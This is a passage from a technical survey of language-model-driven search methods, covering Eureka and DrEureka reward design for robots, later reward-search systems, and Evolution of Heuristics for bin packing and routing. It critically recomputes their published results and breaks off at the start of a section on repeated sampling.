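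However, some of the sixteen samples can repeat the same idea. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) compares two rewards from the same Eureka round for a four-legged "ant" robot. They follow the same logic but give their main component different names (`forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`). Eureka does a full training run for each of them.

Eureka puts only the latest round's best reward function in the next prompt, even if an earlier round produced a better one. It saves the best one overall and returns it at the end, but the search can continue from a worse one. The minimal loop described earlier, with a population of one, avoids this because it replaces its program only when the new one scores better. Ma and colleagues trim the history because the model's context is limited, and report that this simplification works well in practice.

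### Reward reflection

The report on the winner's training is called *reward reflection*. It lists the value of every reward component, along with F, at ten points during training, and adds the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Ma and colleagues show one for a humanoid that should run fast. The reward had two components, exp(speed) and exp(torso height). These are three of the ten checkpoints:

| | First | Fifth | Last |
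|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Task score F | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The score alone shows only that the robot runs and could run faster, while the components also show that the posture term hardly changed and was far smaller than the speed term. According to advice in the prompt, the model should rescale, rewrite or discard a component that stays nearly constant, scale down one that is far larger than the rest, and start again from scratch if success stays near zero.

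GPT-4 changed the components to exp(speed/5) and exp(height/10) and added a penalty for effort. At a speed of 5 and a torso height of 1.2, a small increase in speed had raised the reward about 45 times as much as an equal increase in height, and the change reduced that ratio to about five. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The model's explanations are less reliable than its results. In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and GPT-4 added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities. The code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) whenever the speed is above 5. This is about 0.9 at a speed of 5.01 but less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so fast spinning is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though some of that gain may be luck, since each candidate gets only one training run. The loop can work even when the explanation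 is wrong, because each reward function is scored by how well the trained robot performs.

To test whether reflection matters, Ma and colleagues reduced the report to the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for robots with many joints, where more components have to work together. The figure describes a typical search because they averaged over restarts, whereas in their other experiments they reported the best restart.

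### Results against human-written rewards

The main experiment covers 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 come from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, in which a pair of robot hands must throw objects, open bottles or stack blocks. The researchers who designed the tasks also wrote shaped rewards for them, which serve as the human baseline.

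Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 (83%) overall. According to the abstract, Eureka "outperforms human experts" on 83% of the tasks, so that figure apparently counts ties as wins.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score is

(F with the method's reward − F with the sparse reward) / |F with the human reward − F with the sparse reward|

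where the sparse reward is F itself, used directly for training. A score of 0 means that the new reward is no better than F, and 1 means human level. If the human reward barely improves on the sparse one, the denominator is tiny and the score explodes. One Eureka reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited every task to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Counting 11.98 in full would have added 31 percentage points to the average over 29 tasks.

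Some of the human rewards were weak. The one for the kettle task produced an 11% success rate. "Human level" here means the level of the rewards that ship with the benchmarks, and an expert given 400 training runs and a score for each might do better. On the other hand, the benchmark designers had tuned the PPO settings to suit the human rewards, and Eureka had to use the same settings.

The reported scores are also peak values. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, took the highest F that each reached at any of ten checkpoints, and averaged the five. Training new policies keeps lucky scores from the search out of the result, but taking the peak hides instability. In one run with the human reward for throwing an object from one hand to the other, success peaked at 33% and fell to 3% by the last checkpoint. The same rule applies to every method, but it probably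 helps rewards with erratic training curves, and Eureka's curves were on average less smooth than those for the human rewards.

The other automated method in the comparison was L2R, short for *Language to Rewards*. In L2R, a language model fills in a template describing the motion, and a second prompt turns the description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as pole balancing but much worse on complex ones, even after only Eureka's first round, when both had tried the same number of rewards.

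L2R's reward for the running humanoid shows why. It has three equally weighted terms, for a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target. The speed term is highest at 3.6, so it doesn't reward running as fast as possible, and the reward had a normalised score of 0. Ma and colleagues had to build these templates themselves because L2R was designed for one robot with many tasks. They included components of the human rewards to help L2R, but a better template might have narrowed the gap.

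Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's reward and the human one at every step of a training run and found that they were usually only weakly correlated, especially on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative and Eureka's reward still did better. The method also worked in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where its humanoid reached a speed of 7.68, against 5.92 with the official reward. Scores fell with the older GPT-3.5 but stayed at or above human level on most Isaac Gym tasks. In a small test with 32 samples, improving rewards over several rounds worked better than generating a single large batch.

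### Pen spinning and its curriculum

Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that twirls a pen. To achieve this, Ma and colleagues had to add a second stage of training to the reward search. They first had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and trained a policy with it. They then continued training that policy, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up a spin. The simulator switched to the next target whenever the pen came close enough to the current one.

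After this second stage, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. The policy from the first stage couldn't complete a single cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the sequence from the start. The human-designed curriculum was therefore essential. All three policies used the Eureka reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human-written reward would have worked with the same curriculum.

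### Starting from human rewards and human comments

Eureka can also start from a reward that a person wrote, by treating it as the best reward from the first round. On every two-handed task where Ma and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. On the kettle task, one round of changes raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

The original kettle reward subtracts the distance between each hand's fingers and its handle, and adds a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket. The bonus applies only if each hand's summed finger distance is below 0.7. According to the reflection, the left hand's distance usually stayed around 0.85, so the bonus usually didn't apply. GPT-4 multiplied the bonus by five and flattened the distance terms. Relative to the distances, the bonus then counted roughly 17 times as much as before for one hand and 25 times as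 much for the other. This example is consistent with Ma and colleagues' suggestion that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward.

When a goal is hard to measure, a person's comments can replace the automatic report. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid, generating one reward per round instead of 16. Under the first policy, the robot moved forward in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. Under the next, it alternated its legs but kept its torso very low. After the person asked for upright running, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then discouraged hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for the penalty to be restored.

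The researchers kept the comments colloquial so that non-experts could give them. However, the last comment is about a missing line in the code, which someone who only watched the robot would not have noticed.

Twenty students who had no part in the research then compared videos of this humanoid and of the best one from the automatic search. In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues report that 15 preferred the humanoid shaped by comments, although it ran more slowly, at 5.58 compared with 7.53. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But everyone judged the same pair of robots, so the study provides little evidence about how often such feedback would help on other tasks.

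### DrEureka: from simulation to real robots

All of these robots were simulated. When Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, ran an ordinary Eureka policy on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, the robot did not walk at all. A search that selects on a simulated score does not penalize policies for straining the motors or using movements that work only in the simulator. DrEureka addresses this in three steps.

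It first adds a safety instruction to Eureka's prompt, asking for reward terms that favour stable and smooth movement. The model can then balance these terms against the rest of the reward, which is difficult if someone adds them afterwards.

In the second step, the system tests how much the simulated physics can vary before the trained policy fails. It changes one property at a time, such as friction or gravity, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.

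Finally, GPT-4 receives these limits and proposes 16 *domain randomisation* settings, which specify the range over which each property should vary during training. A policy that works under many versions of the physics is more likely to work in the real world. For restitution, or bounciness, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the allowed range on the grounds that the robot was not supposed to bounce.

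In this last step, Ma and colleagues tested all 16 policies on the real robot rather than searching for the best one, because each policy trains under different physics and their simulated scores are not comparable. The robot had to walk along a five-metre track at a target speed of 2 m/s.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 |
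| Eureka | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4 not given the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The average is the fairest comparison with the human design, because picking the best of 16 policies requires tests on the real robot. Adding safety terms to the reward accounts for most of the improvement over Eureka, raising the speed from 0 to 1.21 m/s, and randomisation adds the rest. Without the limits measured in the simulator, however, GPT-4's randomisation choices gave worse results than no randomisation. Fifteen of the 16 policies trained that way made the robot move so jerkily that it was dangerous, and many triggered its power cut-off.

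Results were more mixed for a robot hand that had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, against 3.24 for the human design, which is 2.9 times as far. That is an increase of 190%, not the "nearly 300% more" given in the paper's introduction. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

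DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward or randomisation settings to compare with. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average while loosely strapped to a person who could catch it. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it balanced for more than four minutes, including on grass and while someone kicked the ball. The simulator couldn't reproduce a soft, bouncing ball faithfully, so the task was a good test of whether the randomisation worked.

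### Searches that remember more

Most later work on reward search tries to use more of the information that Eureka discards. *REvolve* (2024) keeps a population of rewards, as FunSearch does with programs, and creates new ones by mutation and crossover. Originally, people compared videos of the trained agents, and their preferences determined the scores. Later comparisons between methods use an automatic version of REvolve that selects on F.

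Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. They choose which reward to revise next using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search favours branches that have produced high scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. On hard tasks nearly all early rewards score zero, so the model also estimates how likely each one is to produce an expert policy. The researchers then use five types of prompt to get revisions that change the reward's structure, adjust its weights, combine it with other good rewards, apply a lesson from the whole branch, or differ from what the tree already contains.

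*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the model three roles. The Explorer looks for new kinds of reward, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one, and the Evolver combines two from the pool. After an opening round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates. By the last round it writes none, and the other two write eight each. This changing schedule gave a 90% success rate at taking the cap off a pen, compared with 73% for a fixed split.

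Chang and colleagues compared the four methods on six Isaac Gym tasks. Each method used Qwen3-Max and a budget of 80 rewards, so Eureka ran without its five restarts. The first column gives the published average normalised scores, and the second gives the averages without the cabinet task, calculated from the published task scores.

| Method | All six tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
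| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |

(REvolve's task scores average 1.97, not 1.85.) The ranking is the same in both columns, but about 80% of R2E's lead over Eureka comes from the cabinet task. Robots trained with the human reward open the cabinet only 12% of the time, and these averages have no upper limit like the one Ma and colleagues used. R2E's improvement in success rate, from Eureka's 38% to 100%, is real, but the normalised score turns it into a gain of five times human performance. Across the other five tasks, R2E averaged about 0.23 more than Eureka's 1.13.

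The same thing happens in the RF-Agent experiments. With GPT-4o and 80 reward functions per method, Gao and colleagues report averages over seven tasks of 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. Without the cabinet task, the averages fall to about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the gap is wider, at roughly 1.25 to 0.83. A careful search seems to matter more when the model proposing the rewards is weak, though the evidence comes from only two models.

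Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on ten two-handed tasks with a larger budget of 512 rewards per method. On three tasks where the human-written rewards work well, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the performance of those rewards. RF-Agent matched them or did slightly better. Eureka's original human-level results therefore depended on GPT-4 as well as the loop.

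When Chang and colleagues enlarged R2E's pool of stored rewards from five to 16, the ant's speed fell from 7.26 to 3.84, because weaker rewards entered the pool and served as parents. Extra rounds raised success with the pen cap from 39% after one round to 90% after five, but only to 92% after seven.

All of these methods use a rule set in advance to select which earlier rewards to build on. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) instead lets a language model agent decide, and tests this with 72 or 128 rewards per task.

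### Changing what each training run costs and tells

Neither a tree nor a pool reduces the training each candidate needs. Gao and colleagues identify repeated training runs as the main limitation of their own method and of Eureka and REvolve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several ways to address this. One system, ROSKA, starts training each policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. This saves time, but a reward's score depends partly on earlier rewards. Another system, R★, creates a quarter of each batch by moving components between old rewards, without calling the language model. It then adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit evaluations from critic programs, which the model also writes.

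*MLREF* (2026) uses shorter runs to compare candidates, training a policy for 3,000 epochs on each one and for 20,000 only on the final reward. The search may therefore choose a reward that produces fast early progress and then a plateau over one that produces slower progress but a better policy in the end.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each run. They point out that policies selected by success rate often reach the goal in ways that don't fit the instructions. In their system, a model that can interpret images watches the trained robot, summarises what went wrong and revises the reward, which automates the role of the person who noticed the duck walk.

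Eureka takes the agent's observations as given, but a better reward may also not help if the agent can't observe what it needs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore searches jointly over the reward code and the code that turns the simulator's raw state into observations.

On real robots, the reward often has to recognise success from camera images. *ENPIRE* (2026) has coding agents write such rewards and grades them without training a robot. For a robot that fastens zip ties, people recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, and the agent had to write a detector that classified them accurately within 150 milliseconds. The agent could study its mistakes, but it could not train on the test images or change how the score was calculated. Grading a candidate this way takes far less computation than a PPO run, but it doesn't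 test whether a robot can learn to fasten zip ties from the reward.

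## Evolution of Heuristics: evolving the idea together with the code

FunSearch and Eureka carry earlier candidates forward as code. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) also stores the idea behind each program as a short description in plain language, and the model revises both together. Fei Liu and colleagues at Huawei and two universities developed EoH independently of FunSearch and present it in *Evolution of Heuristics*. They wanted a search that an ordinary user could afford, with a few thousand queries to the model instead of a million.

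### A thought, some code and a score

Each member of EoH's population consists of a description of the heuristic, a Python function and a score. The description, which Liu and colleagues call a *thought*, is usually one sentence long. The function has a fixed name, inputs and outputs.

The best packing rule from their main run shows how thought and code relate. The thought mentions a weighted average of the "utilization ratio", a "dynamic adjustment" and an "exponentially decaying factor". The code scores a bin with b units of free space, for an item of size s that would leave r = b − s units, as

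b / (eʳ · (eʳ + 0.7)) + (s / b) · √r + 0.3

with 0.8 in place of 0.3 if r is more than three times s. For an item of size 40, which is about average in the training data, and bins of capacity 100, the formula gives these scores:

| Space left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 26 | 40 | 60 (empty bin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.83 | 5.69 | 2.35 | 2.01 | 2.83 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 3.40 |

If possible, the rule puts the item where it leaves a gap of at most one unit. Otherwise it prefers a gap of about 40, enough for another item of the same size, and it opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 2 to 26 units. FunSearch also found this strategy of fitting items tightly or leaving plenty of room. The thought lists the formula's components but does not describe this strategy, so a reader still has to work out why the rule is good.

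Herrmann and Pallez find this function hard to explain, though less opaque than FunSearch's Weibull rule because a bin's score doesn't depend on the bin next to it. Their rule for the same distribution puts an item in a bin where it would leave a gap of at most 1. If no bin fits that closely, it picks the roomiest bin that would keep more than 21 units free. The rule uses 0.15% fewer bins than EoH's on average, and they can tune its two thresholds on a laptop in a few minutes.

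### Five prompts

EoH doesn't need a starting program, because the model writes the first 20 heuristics from a description of the task. The model is told that each item goes to the bin with the highest score and that the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Davis's main complaint about FunSearch, that the model is never given the problem, therefore doesn't apply to EoH.

After that, EoH creates new heuristics with five prompts. E1 and E2 are for exploration, and M1 to M3 modify an existing heuristic.

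| Prompt | Parents | Request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5 | Design a heuristic as different as possible from the parents |
| E2 | 5 | Identify the idea that the parents share, then design a new heuristic based on it |
| M1 | 1 | Modify the heuristic to improve its performance |
| M2 | 1 | Keep the heuristic but try different parameter settings |
| M3 | 1 | Identify the main components, look for redundant ones and simplify the code |

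Every prompt asks for the description before the code, so the model chooses an idea before it writes the function. The published example of E2 gives the thought and code of each of the five parent heuristics but not their scores, so the model has to build on them with no indication of which works best.

The whole procedure for bin packing is:

```
population = 20 heuristics written from the task description
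repeat 20 times:
    offspring = []
    for prompt in [E1, E2, M1, M2, M3]:
        repeat 20 times:
            parents       = pick(population)    # five for E1 and E2, otherwise one
            thought, code = language_model(prompt, parents)
            if code runs:
                offspring.add(thought, code, score(code))
    population = best 20 of (population + offspring)
return the best heuristic in the population
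```

A run takes 20 generations × 20 individuals × 5 prompts = 2,000 queries, plus 20 for the initial population. Liu and colleagues used a population of 10 for their two other problems, which halves the 2,000 queries to 1,000.

### Mild selection of parents, strict selection of survivors

To pick parents, EoH ranks the population by score and chooses the heuristic of rank r with probability

p ∝ 1 / (r + N)

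where N is the size of the population. With N = 20, the best heuristic has a weight of 1/21 and the worst 1/40. EoH therefore picks the best only 40/21 ≈ 1.9 times as often as the worst, or about 7.0% of the time against 3.7%. The ratio is 2N/(N + 1), which stays below 2 for a population of any size. FunSearch's rule favours high scores far more strongly.

Most of the selection in EoH happens at the end of a generation, when it keeps the best 20 heuristics from up to 100 new ones and the 20 old ones. Any heuristic it keeps has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent, whatever its rank. The best heuristic is never lost, because the old ones are included in the selection. However, EoH has a single population, with no islands or restarts, so if variants of one successful rule fill all 20 places, only the prompts can introduce something new.

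### Results on bin packing

Liu and colleagues ran EoH with GPT-3.5 on five lists of 5,000 items from the Weibull distribution. The best score in the population, the lower bound divided by the number of bins used, rose from 0.962 to 0.993, which means the excess over the lower bound fell from about 4.0% to 0.7%. Best fit uses about 4% more bins than the lower bound on such lists, so the model had apparently written a rule about as good as best fit before much evolution had happened.

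They then tested the final rule on 15 sets of five lists each, with three list lengths and five bin capacities from 100 to 500. These are the average percentages of excess bins for each list length, calculated from the published results:

| Items per list | Best fit | FunSearch's rule | EoH's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.55 | 5.01 | 2.16 |
| 5,000 | 3.90 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 3.93 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

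Over all 15 sets, EoH's rule uses an average of 1.18% too many bins and FunSearch's uses 2.23%, but most of that difference comes from the short lists. On those lists, FunSearch's rule does worse than best fit at capacities of 300, 400 and 500. At 500 it uses 6.75% too many bins, compared with 4.50% for best fit and 2.13% for EoH. On lists of 10,000 items, FunSearch's rule is better than EoH's at capacities of 100, 200 and 300. At a capacity of 100, it uses 0.33% too many bins, compared with 0.61% for EoH. The two rules tie on the type of list that both searches trained on.

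The independent tests in *Beyond the Hype* show a similar pattern at capacity 100. EoH's rule was clearly better on 1,000 items, at 2.18% against 3.66%. FunSearch's was slightly better on 5,000 and clearly better on 10,000. EoH's rule had neither the lowest nor the highest average excess on any of the 12 benchmark datasets from other sources.

### Steering a local search

For the other two problems, EoH evolves one part of an existing search method. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A *local search* starts from a tour and keeps making small changes that shorten it, such as moving one city to another place in the order. It gets stuck when no small change helps. *Guided local search* then alters the distances between cities so that the current tour looks worse, resumes the local search, and repeats. EoH evolves the function that alters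 the distances. This function takes the distance matrix, the current tour and a count of how often the search has used each link between two cities.

The function that EoH found changes the length d of each link on the current tour to

0.9 · d + 2 · (u + d / d̄ − 0.3 · k)

where u is a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, d̄ is the average distance between cities, and k is the link's use as a fraction of the most-used link's. On a map one unit wide, this adds at least 0.8 to every link, while the average link in a good tour of 100 cities is about 0.08. The search is thus strongly pushed off its current tour. The thought describes this as "a pheromone-like effect", a term from ant colony methods, in which pheromone makes a link *more* attractive. The code does the reverse, and the selection step never notices because it looks only at the score.

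On 1,000 random problems with 100 cities, local search alone produced tours 4.0% longer than the optimum on average, and the original guided local search reduced this to 0.66%. KGLS, a hand-made version that draws on knowledge of routing problems, reached 0.035%, and EoH reached 0.025%. The hand-made framework therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over local search alone. On 29 problems from the standard library TSPLIB, EoH's tours were 0.28% longer than the optimum on average, compared with 0.36% for KGLS. EoH did better than KGLS on 11 problems, tied on 13 and did worse on five.

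Problems of this size are a test bed because good solvers already exist. Concorde, an exact solver, found the optimal tour of 100 cities in 0.22 seconds on average, while EoH's method took 4.5 seconds.

In flow shop scheduling, all jobs must pass through the same machines in the same order, and the task is to find the job sequence that finishes soonest. EoH evolved a function that, when the search is stuck, alters the processing times and chooses which jobs to move. The function selects a random subset of the machines, gives them random weights, picks the 30% of jobs with the longest weighted times, and multiplies some of their times by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2.

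Liu and colleagues compared the evolved strategy with one written by hand for the same framework, which isolates the evolved part's contribution. Across 11 sets of standard test problems, EoH's schedules took on average 0.23% longer than the best ones published in 1993, while those from the hand-written strategy took 0.36% longer. EoH was better on eight of the 11 sets. Local search without either strategy produced schedules that averaged 2.20% longer.

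### Do the thoughts help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions matter by running EoH and three reduced versions of it three times each on bin packing with 5,000 items. The table shows the excess bins as a percentage.

| Parents shown as | Model's output | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.92, 1.25, 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Thoughts | Thought, then code in a separate query | 3.72, 1.66, 1.00 | 2.13 |
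| Thoughts and code | Thought, then code in a separate query | 0.79, 0.76, 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Thoughts and code (EoH) | Thought and code together | 0.68, 0.67, 0.62 | 0.66 |

EoH's worst run beat the best run of every other version. Three runs are few, but if EoH and the code-only version were equally good, all three EoH runs would beat every code-only run only one time in 20. Results also varied much less when the prompt included both the thought and the code. A thought on its own leaves out details such as constants, so the model has to reinvent them each time. Part of the benefit may come from making GPT-3.5 write a plan before its code. Newer models often plan without being asked, so the thoughts might help them less.

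A separate experiment tested the prompts, using the same initial population and number of heuristics for each version. On 5,000 items at the training capacity of 100, a version limited to E1 produced a rule with 0.99% excess bins. Adding E2 gave 0.97%, and the full set of prompts gave 0.80%. At a capacity of 500, which was not used in training, the three rules had 55.48%, 1.36% and 0.78% excess bins. Looking for an idea that several good heuristics share, as E2 does, may therefore help mainly by producing rules that work on new kinds of lists.

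However, this experiment compares only one final rule per version, and one rule's result can be misleading. The code-only version limited to E1, called EoC, produced a rule that used 148.63% too many bins on lists of 1,000 items at capacity 100. But when Sim and colleagues tried that rule on their 12 datasets, it came fourth out of ten, ahead of EoH's rule, and won one dataset outright. The repeated runs in the table are better evidence for the value of the thoughts than this one rule's poor result.

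EoH can also start from an expert's work. When Liu and colleagues put FunSearch's published packing rule into the initial population, the average excess fell from 0.66% to 0.55%, and all three seeded runs beat all three unseeded ones. The seeded runs benefit from the computation that went into finding FunSearch's rule, so the total computation behind them is much more than 2,000 queries.

### Is EoH more efficient than FunSearch?

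Liu and colleagues contrast EoH's 2,000 queries with the roughly one million they attribute to FunSearch, but EoH used GPT-3.5 and FunSearch used Codey. The choice of model also affected results within EoH. Excess bins, averaged over three runs, ranged from 0.66% with GPT-3.5 to 1.41% with DeepSeek. With each of the four models tested, EoH still did better than 10,000 independent samples from GPT-3.5.

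A bigger problem is that the main comparison uses FunSearch's published rule to represent the method. The comparison shows that EoH found a good rule with 2,000 queries, but not what FunSearch would have found with the same number. A long search may make most of its progress early, as FunSearch's best run on admissible sets did.

Zhang and colleagues made the fairer comparison, giving both methods the same starting program, seven language models and 10,000 candidates per run. They ran each combination five times. The table shows the number of models for which each method's best run beat the other's.

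| Problem | FunSearch better | Tie | EoH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, Weibull | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Bin packing, OR | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Admissible sets | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Travelling salesman | 3 | 1 | 3 |

On the Weibull lists, FunSearch's best runs had between 0.59% and 0.71% excess bins, so FunSearch doesn't need a million candidates for this problem either. EoH did beat it with GPT-3.5, the model used in the original EoH experiments, with 0.63% excess bins against FunSearch's 0.68%.

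On the travelling salesman problem, EoH beat FunSearch with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while FunSearch matched or beat EoH with the four models specialised for code. This may be because EoH's prompts require a model to follow several instructions in ordinary language, whereas FunSearch's only require it to continue some code. But the packing results don't follow this pattern, and all the gaps on the travelling salesman problem were below 0.02%.

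Zhang and colleagues' comparison put EoH at some disadvantage by raising its population from 20 to 100 and seeding it with the common starting program. When they restored the original settings with GPT-3.5, EoH's average gap on admissible sets fell from 7.89% to 6.85%, better than FunSearch's 7.33%. The change made almost no difference on the other problems. Several of the researchers also worked on EoH, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. EoH is an inexpensive and effective search, but its reported 500-fold advantage comes from comparing two particular experiments and doesn't establish how the methods themselves compare.

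### What the successors changed

EoH's prompts don't explain why one parent heuristic is better than another. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second language model role, the reflector, to guide the generator that writes the heuristics. The system picks two working heuristics with different scores and tells the reflector which is better. The reflector compares them and suggests improvements, and the generator uses these hints to write a new heuristic. The reflector also keeps a running summary of its hints, which the generator uses to modify the best heuristic found so far.

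In one test, the prompts didn't reveal that the problem was the travelling salesman problem, but the reflector correctly inferred what the scores measured after comparing two heuristics. Ye and colleagues also compared ReEvo with a classic genetic programming system on rules that build a tour one city at a time. Across 21 problems from TSPLIB, ReEvo's tours were on average 14.6% longer than the optimum, compared with 16.7% for genetic programming and 25.4% for always going to the nearest city.

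Other successors changed how the search stores and chooses parent heuristics. According to *ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026), MCTS-AHD uses the same kind of tree search for heuristics that RF-Agent uses for reward functions. The search can therefore still develop a weak heuristic into a better one, whereas EoH discards it at the end of the generation. HSEvo keeps the written reflections and adds explicit diversity criteria to keep the population from settling too early on one kind of rule.

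EoH-S evolves a small set of complementary heuristics instead of a single one. It scores a set by how well its best member does on each problem. In the worked example at the start, best fit and the exact-fit rule each needed seven bins in total for three short lists. Using the better rule for each list reduces the total to six. For online packing, though, someone would have to know which rule suits the items before they arrive.

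*RefineEvo* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prompts during the search. EoH uses all five of its prompts in every generation, whether or not they are helping. In RefineEvo, a planner chooses which prompts to use based on how varied the population is and how often each prompt has recently produced working code and improvements. It also rewrites any prompts that keep failing. The system compares each new heuristic with its parent and stores the lesson, good or bad, with the conditions under which it applies. Later prompts include the stored lessons that best match the current situation.

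Wu and colleagues ran the main methods with the same language model, DeepSeek-V3. Lower is better in every results column. The first two give the length of tours built city by city, and the next two give the excess bins on lists of 5,000 items. The last gives the gap from the optimum for guided local search on 200 cities.

| Method | Tour, 100 cities | Tour, 1,000 cities | Packing, capacity 100 | Packing, capacity 500 | Guided search |
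|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made rule | 9.65 | 28.90 | 2.26% | 0.50% | 0.284% |
| EoH | 8.82 | 27.10 | 0.39% | 0.10% | 0.437% |
| ReEvo | 8.77 | 26.73 | 0.71% | 0.10% | 0.305% |
| HSEvo | 8.74 | 27.31 | 0.33% | 0.50% | not reported |
| MCTS-AHD | 8.73 | 26.72 | 0.31% | 0.50% | 0.234% |
| RefineEvo | 8.54 | 25.85 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.224% |

(The packing figures aren't comparable with those in the EoH paper. On lists of the same length and capacity, best fit had 4.08% excess bins there and 2.26% here.)

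EoH's tours of 100 cities are 8.6% shorter than those of the hand-made greedy rule. ReEvo, HSEvo and MCTS-AHD shorten them by a further 1% or less, and RefineEvo by 3.2%, so most of the gain comes from the original loop. Even RefineEvo's tours are about 9% longer than those of POMO, a neural network trained to solve such problems, although POMO falls far behind on 1,000 cities.

The intermediate methods also have weaknesses. ReEvo is worse than EoH on packing at capacity 100, and HSEvo and MCTS-AHD are no better than best fit at capacity 500. In guided local search, both EoH and ReEvo worsened the hand-designed method. Ye and colleagues reported that ReEvo improved the same kind of search from 0.284% to 0.216%, so the benefit of its critiques seems to depend on the model or the run.

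Wu and colleagues also removed parts of RefineEvo to measure their effect. On TSPLIB, the full system's tours were 11.54% longer than the best known. This gap rose to 15.91% without the stored lessons and 15.63% without prompt rewriting. Lessons from failures mattered more than lessons from successes, since the gap rose to 13.94% without the lessons from failures and to 12.92% without those from successes.

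Planning which prompts to use contributed little to quality. Using every prompt in every generation gave a gap of 11.63% and slightly better tours on the random 100-city problems. The main benefit of planning was that it cut the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, from about 965,000 to 511,000.

RefineEvo's lead also depends on the language model. With DeepSeek-V3, its 100-city tours were 2.6% shorter than ReEvo's, but with GPT-4o they were only 0.4% shorter. A stronger search method and a stronger model may partly substitute for each other, as the RF-Agent experiments also suggested.

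Yazdani and colleagues point out that in EoH, as in ReEvo, HSEvo, MCTS-AHD and EoH-S, the model designs only a component, and people design the algorithm around it. The same is true of methods such as CALM, which also train the language model during the search. *MuEvo* (2026) relaxes this limit somewhat by extending ReEvo to evolve several components of a solver together.

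## How many samples the loops need, and whether selection beats repeated sampling

FunSearch, Eureka and EoH run the same basic loop on very different budgets:

| | FunSearch | Eureka | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | One function inside a fixed skeleton | A complete reward function | A short description of an idea and the function that carries it out |
| What the score measures | The quality of what the whole program produces | How well a robot trained on the reward does the task | The heuristic's average result on training problems |
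| Cost of one score | Seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor | A full training run on a graphics processor | One pass over the training problems, such as five packing lists |
| What the model sees | Two earlier functions in order of score | The last round's best reward and a report on its training | One or five earlier heuristics, as ideas and code |
| What the loop remembers | Ten islands of working programs | The last round's winner, and the best reward so far for the final output | The best 10 or 20 heuristics |
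| How it keeps variety | Separate islands, some of which it regularly wipes | 16 independent samples per round and five restarts | Prompts that ask for something unlike the parents |
| Candidates per run | About a million | 80 | About 2,000 |

Eureka couldn't use a budget like FunSearch's. At up to a day for 80 rewards, a million could take 34 years.

The loop may not need selection at all. *Repeated sampling* draws many candidates independently from the same prompt and keeps the best. It needs no population, its prompts stay short, and it can draw all the samples in parallel.

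### One jump or two steps

If each sample solves the problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent samples solves it is

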